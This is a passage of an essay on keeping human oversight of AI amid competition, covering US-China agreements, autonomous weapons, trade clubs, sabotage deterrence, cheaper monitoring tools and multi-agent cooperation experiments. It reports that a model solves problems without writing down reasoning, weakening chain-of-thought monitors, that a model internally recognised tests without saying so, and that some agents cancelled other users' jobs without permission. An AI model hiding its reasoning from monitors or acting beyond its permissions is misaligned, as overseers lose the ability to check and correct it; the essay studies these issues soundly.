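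Xi visited the White House in September 2026, and China's account of the meeting included the statement that "AI must be kept under human control". The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Both confirmed these steps in nearly the same words (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026).

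In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that the dialogue and the channel have no means of enforcement or verification and wouldn't restrain either country's AI. She compares them to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps meant to make rivals less likely to start a war by accident. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's computers, for example, a quick call over the channel might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack, though each side would hear only what the other chose to report.

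In mid-November, the U.S. and Chinese governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for that month took place.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

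A drone strike on a truck is a military decision, but hardly a major operation. The narrower version would therefore let an army's drones choose their own targets once a general had approved the offensive. Even the broader version requires only that a person be "involved", so nominal oversight would satisfy it.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Analysts interviewed in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the restrictions to test the truce. Bessent insists that competition won't affect the military agreement. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

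### Nuclear missiles can wait, but drones can't

The presidents probably started with nuclear weapons because a country with missiles on submarines gains little by launching a few minutes sooner, while a mistaken launch could destroy both countries. Such a country can survive an attack and still strike back. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

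Suppose automatic launch is worth 1 to a country because it makes retaliation more certain, but adds a 1% chance of an accidental war that would do each side 1,000 units of harm. The country gains 1 and loses an average of 10, so it is better off keeping people in control whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this a game of harmony. The 2024 agreement was easy to make because it probably required neither country to give up anything it wanted.

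Some countries may see human control of nuclear launches differently. The Soviet Union feared that a first strike would kill its leaders, so it built a system called Perimeter that could pass on launch orders after their deaths. A promise to keep people in charge of the final decision also doesn't cover the steps before it. Lonergan warns that bringing AI into the militaries of two nuclear powers creates new dangers even if neither hands over the launch decision. For example, a president with ten minutes to act and only an AI system's assessment to go on would have nominal oversight at best.

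Waiting for a pilot's approval can put an army at a disadvantage on every drone mission. Suppose an army flies 1,000 attack drones a day, and jamming cuts off a fifth of them before the pilot can approve the final approach. If the army requires approval, it loses 200 strikes a day. If it lets the drones decide and they hit the wrong target 2% of the time, it makes 20 mistakes a day. Most of the victims will be civilians or enemy soldiers, so the army that sent the drones suffers little of the harm. Each army therefore gains by dropping approval whatever the other does, though civilians on both sides would be safer if both kept it.

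A promise to keep pilots in control of drones would also be hard to check. Whether a drone waits for its pilot can depend only on its software, which an army could change overnight. A narrower rule might last longer because armies would give up less by obeying it. For example, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would still let armies use such weapons against tanks and radars.

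### Rules for more than two states

The United Nations has been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating rules to limit machines that kill without human control. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel.

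The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. If each party independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it only 28% of the time. In practice, the countries whose weapons matter most are the most likely to object.

In 1995, the convention's members banned laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had come to depend on them. They couldn't agree to ban anti-personnel mines, so the countries that wanted a ban negotiated their own treaty in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. Supporters of a drone treaty could also negotiate their own, but it wouldn't bind the armies that worry them most. Its members might also leave when they felt threatened, as Finland and its neighbours left the mine treaty.

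Britain is trying another route. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the plan for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. It would therefore apply to civilian AI too, where most decisions are made. But it is still only a proposal, and Trump had rejected global rules eleven days before Burnham's call.

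| Agreement or proposal | Promise | Does it bind? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | No | No agreed method |
| Trump and Xi, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | No | They can see that a channel exists, but not which incidents go unreported |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 (Bessent's account) | A person involved in major military operations | No sign that it does | No agreed method |
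| UN talks, November 2026 | To work on a possible accord by 2028 | Governments left this open | There are no rules to check yet |
| Manchester Compact | Human oversight of AI, among other things | Not yet agreed | It would include independent checks |

### Trade as a reward for restraint

Countries can punish one another through trade even without a court. They can form a club whose members keep a shared rule and trade freely with one another, while outsiders lose some of that trade. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out gases that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those gases with countries that stayed out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, though it helped that substitutes for the gases turned out to be affordable.

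Suppose ten countries have the same payoffs as the ten firms, so each gains 3 by dropping human oversight. If an outsider loses 0.5 in trade with each member, a club needs more than six members before an outsider loses more by staying out than it gains by dropping oversight. A small club would struggle to reach that size, because cutting off trade hurts its members too. If each member lost 0.5 for every outsider, each country in a club of four would lose 3 by cutting off the other six, which is more than the 1.33 it gets from keeping oversight. A club therefore has to start large, or include an economy so big that few countries can afford to lose it as a customer.

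Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten to limit trade with China if China refuses a mutual pacing deal. The threat could work, but China can make threats of its own. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need, and American officials were still trying to restore supplies in September 2026.

Access to AI chips seems a more precise reward, since American companies design most of the best ones. Washington would have to offer to lift some of its chip restrictions in return for restraint it could verify. The current restrictions give China no reason to keep people in charge, because they apply whatever China does about human control. Such an offer loses value as China builds its own chips. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the most advanced chips they could still legally buy.

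A club of states could do more to protect human oversight in civilian markets than in war. Its members could admit goods and services only from firms whose human reviewers had passed a test, so a broker that dropped oversight would lose foreign customers. Armies don't sell their decisions about whom to attack, so the club couldn't put the same pressure on them.

### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher way to enforce restraint in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one state tried to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with secret cyberattacks that spoil a model's training, and could end by bombing data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.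 Since each state expects sabotage, none should see much point in racing for dominance.

Even an unreliable threat of sabotage could make a joint pause better than racing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that is level with its rival and rates the harm of a catastrophe at 1 has an expected payoff of 0.57 from racing alone and 0.50 from a joint pause. If sabotage had a 13% chance of leaving the racing state with nothing, the pause would be slightly better.

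But the saboteur has to know when to act. If it waits too long, the dangerous AI may already exist, perhaps in several places, and if it acts too early, it may attack an ordinary commercial project. Suppose a state attacks a commercial project by mistake once every ten years, and one such attack in twenty leads to war. The chance of war is then 0.5% a year, or about 10% over 20 years. Katzke and Futerman treat this risk of war as a reason not to race in the first place.

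Sabotage is also easier to defend against than nuclear retaliation. A state can bury its data centres, spread them out and improve their security, and it has commercial reasons to do some of this. As its defences improve, the threat of sabotage restrains it less, and rivals may feel pressure to attack while sabotage can still work.

The plan would do little to stop the gradual removal of people from decisions. When an army cuts the time its officers have to approve a strike from two minutes to ten seconds, it creates no new target for a rival to bomb. The threat of attack could even speed up the removal, because a state that expects cyberattacks on its data centres at any moment has good reason to let AI defend them without waiting for human approval.

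## Could AI make oversight or agreement cheaper?

Laws and treaties are meant to stop firms and armies from gaining by dropping human oversight. AI could shrink that gain by making oversight faster and cheaper. It might also help competitors reach agreements too complicated for people to negotiate without it.

In the ten-firm example, a firm that drops oversight gains 4 in competition and loses 1. It gains the 4 because human reviewers are slow and expensive. If better tools cut that gain to 0.9, a firm would lose 0.1 overall by dropping oversight, whatever its rivals did. All ten firms would then keep oversight without being forced to.

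### Reading twelve bookings instead of 1,200

The first freight broker could start by giving its reviewers a summary of each booking that points out anything unusual. If this cut a review from two minutes to 30 seconds, reviewing all 1,200 bookings a day would take ten hours instead of 40 and cost $375 instead of $1,500. But once the agents get only one booking in 12,000 badly wrong, even perfect reviewers save only $150 a day, so the reviews would still cost more than they save.

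The broker would save much more if a tool picked out the few bookings that need a person. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of this kind that Anthropic uses to find people misusing its AI model, Claude. After each of Claude's replies, the tool prompts it with a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude's answer includes a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method caught 94% of the high-priority conversations that a stronger automated classifier had flagged. That classifier is also an AI system, so the figure doesn't account for harmful conversations that both missed.

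Suppose a tool for freight bookings worked equally well. It would raise 12 false alarms a day and catch a real error about every eleven days. One person could check the flagged bookings in about 24 minutes a day, for $15. If that person recognised every real error among them, the broker would avoid an average of $141 of damage a day. Oversight would again save more than it cost, until errors became about nine times rarer. Nearly all customers would get their quotes immediately.

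But the reviewer would see about 128 false alarms for every real error, and people who keep finding nothing tend to stop looking. The reviewer would also have little idea of what the tool misses. The tool would let a bad booking through about every 167 days, and a reviewer who also read 12 randomly chosen unflagged bookings a day would find a missed one about every 45 years. Planting errors in the queue would test the tool much sooner.

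The tools that make human oversight cheaper also make it cheaper to replace. The broker might let a second AI system check the flagged bookings instead of a person. In Anthropic's test of its coding agent, an automated check caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did.

### What a model doesn't write down

Reviewers can learn more from an AI system's reasoning than from its final answer. AI agents often write out their reasoning as they work, so a monitoring tool can search it for signs of trouble and call in a person. The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI safety body, warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops. One reason, given in Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), is that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving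 problems without writing down its reasoning.

Researchers are therefore trying to read a model's internal activity directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one AI system to describe a snapshot of a model's activity in ordinary words and another to rebuild the snapshot from that description alone. Both were rewarded according to how accurate the reconstruction was. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers used other methods to confirm the findings.

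Anthropic already runs some monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. But in December 2026, its interpretability team said these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. At the freight broker, such a tool might one day warn a reviewer that an agent had picked a trucker because it expected nobody to check the insurance. For now, a warning would be a good reason to check the booking, but reviewers couldn't safely skip a booking just because the tool raised no warning.

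### Programs that read each other

Even cheap oversight may cost a firm more than the firm gains from it, so competitors could still need an agreement to keep it. A conditional pledge between companies depends on each finding out what the others did. Software could let each company establish what the others will do before anyone acts.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers games in which each player submits a computer program that chooses for them and can read the text of the other programs. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

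The two large brokers each get 3 if both keep oversight and 1 if both drop it. If only one drops it, that broker gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both submit Tennenholtz's program, the texts match, so both programs keep oversight and each broker gets 3. If one submits anything else, the other's program drops oversight, so the broker that deviated gets at most 1. The two therefore cooperate without needing a court, even if they will never meet again.

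Tennenholtz proved a result about programs that holds for any number of players, and Kalai and colleagues later proved much the same result for binding commitments between two players. Under Tennenholtz's result, the ten firms could sustain any feasible outcome in which no firm gets less than 0, including one in which each firm gets 10.

Cooperation that requires identical programs is fragile, because one extra space could make two well-meaning brokers both drop oversight. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed programs that use mathematical logic to prove how another program will behave. These programs can cooperate without identical code, and they never cooperate with a program that defects.

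With this approach, each broker trusts its rival's software instead of the rival. It has to know that the program it reads is the one its rival will run, and that the rival will act on the program's output. Tennenholtz points out that a computer running the programs doesn't necessarily have the authority to act on their output. A booking system could at least block each booking until an employee clicked "approve". But its code couldn't guarantee that the employee had read the booking, so rivals could still end up with nominal oversight.

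Today's AI agents are also much harder to understand than Tennenholtz's two-line program, because their choices come from billions of numbers. To predict how a rival's agent would behave, a broker would need the kind of interpretability tools that Anthropic doesn't yet trust as a main defence.

### Paying rivals to keep their reviewers

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining were cheap. A factory could pay its neighbours to accept some smoke, for example, or the neighbours could pay the factory to install a filter. In practice, the people affected have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce the deal, which often costs more than the deal is worth.

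Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, proposes giving each person an AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. (Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) If a child on your street had asthma, the family's agent could set a price for diesel trucks to drive past. A delivery company's agent would then pay it or choose another route. The agents of 10,000 residents could instantly join to bargain with a factory.

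The ten firms could use such agents to pay one another for keeping oversight. Suppose each firm promises to pay 0.34 to every rival that keeps it. If all ten keep oversight, each firm pays out 3.06 and receives 3.06, so it ends up with 10. A firm that drops oversight gets 13 but still owes its rivals 3.06 and receives nothing, leaving it with 9.94. These payments make keeping oversight the better choice whatever the others do. Ten firms would need 90 promises and a thousand would need 999,000, which is far too many for people to negotiate, though software could do it easily.

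Easier bargaining doesn't make anyone take part, though. If nine firms made such promises to one another, the tenth could refuse, drop oversight and get 13. Krier suggests two ways to deal with people who hold out. The first is a bargaining club, in which each member privately states the lowest price they would accept and software turns these into a single offer. Anyone who overstates their price risks losing the deal. This discourages people from asking for too much money, but it is less useful against a firm that wants the others to make a deal without it. Krier's second suggestion is to charge a fee to people who keep naming unreasonable prices. A similar fee could work on the tenth firm, but only if somebody had the power to collect it.

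Krier expects reputation systems and automated escrow to enforce most deals. In automated escrow, software holds the money until both sides have done their part. These systems could work well for the diesel truck, because a camera can record which street it took. But to release a payment for human oversight, the software would need evidence that someone at the broker was really reading the bookings. The scheme also depends on each agent being loyal to the person it represents, not to the company that built it.

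Agreements also depend on bargaining power. If the law lets firms automate freely, members of the public who want human oversight have to offer the firms something for it. A truck driver who has lost a job to AI has little to offer, however well an AI agent negotiates. Krier would settle questions about a community's values by giving everyone an equal vote rather than by bargaining. But the essay acknowledges the economist Daron Acemoglu's objection that people with political power can't credibly promise not to exploit it. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar worry about governments that no longer need their citizens.

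### Would a loyal AI for everyone be enough?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that if everyone had an AI that truly represented their interests and managed their assets and power for them, people would not be disempowered, and the AIs would eventually start working on the problem of disempowerment on their behalf. Another commenter in the same online discussion compared such an AI to prosthetic legs, which extend what a person can do, rather than a sedan chair, in which others carry them.

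One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that even fully loyal representatives might fail to solve important collective action problems in people's favour, though he wasn't certain. He thought it depended on whether these problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. For example, suppose several small states in an arms race each had an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to be first to make a threat they couldn't take back. A state with a less sophisticated diplomat might refuse a complicated deal because it feared being outmanoeuvred later.

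He also imagined monkeys who live in a valuable forest next to a city, with human advocates who sincerely represent them. The advocates never betray the monkeys, but they have to look after them, so they can't earn as much as the other people in the city, who care only about their own growth. The advocates gradually lose influence. Companies keep bidding for the land and the government keeps taxing it. Even the monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent.

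The story is a version of the argument that firms without oversight can outgrow the rest. The speed depends on how much serving people costs. If people own half of all wealth and it grows 2 percentage points a year more slowly than the other half, their share will fall to a quarter in about 55 years. Loyal AIs would have decades to notice the trend and propose a remedy, such as a tax on the faster-growing half. That supports Greenblatt's argument as long as people still have enough power to get the tax passed. His argument is weaker for someone who starts with no assets or power for an AI to manage.

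### When agents play for people

A few experiments bear on whether artificial agents would help people cooperate. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), Fernández Domingos and colleagues had groups of six play a ten-round game in which players could put some of their money into a common fund each round. If the fund missed its target, everyone would probably lose whatever they had kept. Groups whose members each chose an artificial agent to play for them reached the target more often than groups whose members played for themselves.

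The agents followed simple rules that nobody could change once the game started, so a player couldn't give in to temptation halfway through or stop contributing out of anger at another player. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. Many participants still preferred to play for themselves, perhaps because they valued control. They may also have distrusted the agents, since participants wrongly expected agents to contribute less than people.

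Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, say it is still an open question whether handing decisions to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest. They cite research in which even a few agents that always cooperated helped sustain cooperation among people.

Language models behave less predictably than agents with fixed rules. *Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven models in the AI race game that people had played for a £2 prize. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. If a firm let a model decide how much risk to take, its choice of model would therefore determine much of its strategy.

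The firm's instructions could matter just as much, because an AI that loyally represents someone who wants to race will probably race. In races with three to five players, the researchers sometimes added a sentence to the prompt about the company executive's attitude to risk. When GPT-5-nano was in the lead, it played unsafe 6% of the time for the most cautious executives and 63% for the boldest.

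A safe move also doesn't prove that a model understands the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. Larger models may do better.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 scenarios in which two parties face a high-stakes choice. In one, a defence minister has to decide whether to limit autonomous weapons without knowing what a rival will do. Fifteen models each played against copies of themselves. They reached the best result for both sides combined in 61% of scenarios overall, but in 47% of prisoner's dilemmas and only 57% of assurance games.

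Here too, the models varied widely around the average. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 98% and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. When the researchers showed only the payoffs, without the story, the models made the selfish choice about 91% of the time. This is a bad sign for business, where an agent is likely to see decisions mostly as dollar figures.

Competition could also push people towards less cooperative agents. With the two large brokers' payoffs, a broker whose agent always cooperates gets 3 against another cooperative agent and 0 against a selfish one. With a selfish agent, it would get 5 and 1 instead. The brokers would be in a prisoner's dilemma about which agent to use. In line with this, when Cobben and colleagues had different models play each other, the results were 6 percentage points worse on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

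### One agent or many?

Cobben and colleagues also described to the models five arrangements that might help them cooperate, but didn't enforce any of them. Binding contracts raised the share of best outcomes by just 3 percentage points. In games of chicken, they increased collisions from 6% to 38%, because models often kept going when told that the other side would give way. A trusted mediator who privately told each side what to do worked best by far, raising the share of best outcomes by 31 points.

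In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested more everyday conflicts. In one setting, four to sixteen researchers each wanted an AI agent to run their jobs overnight, but their shared budget was too small for all the jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent that served everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result. When each researcher had their own agent, the group achieved only 30%, even though the agents could message one another. Groups with separate agents also did worse in the other three settings, which included scheduling urgent patients at a clinic.

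The separate agents mostly failed because none of them took charge of the shared budget. As groups grew from four users to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission, while those based on Opus 5 never did.

Being able to talk didn't always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could message one another succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 81% for those that couldn't. This gives some reason to doubt that easy communication will lead to good deals, although these agents, unlike Krier's, weren't negotiating over prices.

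When the researchers told the clinic's agents to put urgent patients first and to follow up on what they learned, Opus 5's success rate rose to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. In the budget setting, adding a lead agent that ranked jobs by value let groups of four and eight agents do better than the single agent. So separate agents can work well together, but in these cases the researchers or a lead agent set their shared priorities.

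### Good results without control

Someone has to choose the mediator or write the rules for a shared agent. A single agent serving a thousand freight brokers could arrange their business efficiently, but it would also have the power to put some brokers' interests ahead of others'. Krier wants many personal agents partly to avoid that kind of central control.

The main objection to using AI for both oversight and bargaining is that people might get everything they would have asked for and still lose the power to ask for something else. Suppose the tool that cuts the ten firms' competitive gain to 0.9 also leaves reviewers with so little to decide that each firm's oversight adds only 0.5 to everyone's payoff, instead of 1. A firm would then gain 0.4 by dropping oversight. Even if all ten kept it, each would get 5 instead of 10.

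One reply is that people have always acted through others. Clients who hire a lawyer and union members who send a negotiator keep control because they can reject the deal or dismiss their representative. An AI representative could be used in the same way. AI agents for a thousand brokers might work out a contract that keeps human approval for certain bookings, which the brokers could then read and vote on. The brokers would have used AI to bargain once so that they could keep making many later decisions themselves.

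Krier's agents would handle a million small deals in the background, too many for anyone to read. People could change the general instructions they give their agents, but they might rarely bother. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter on AI agents in markets, predicts that users will weigh the quality of a decision against the effort an agent saves them, and that some will knowingly accept worse decisions to avoid thinking about them.

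At the freight broker, the tool's effect depends largely on who decides which bookings it flags. If the staff tell it to send them every load of medicine and every unusually low price, it helps them apply their own judgement to more bookings than they could read. If the supplier decides, and a thousand brokers use the same tool, one company controls what the reviewers at all of them see.
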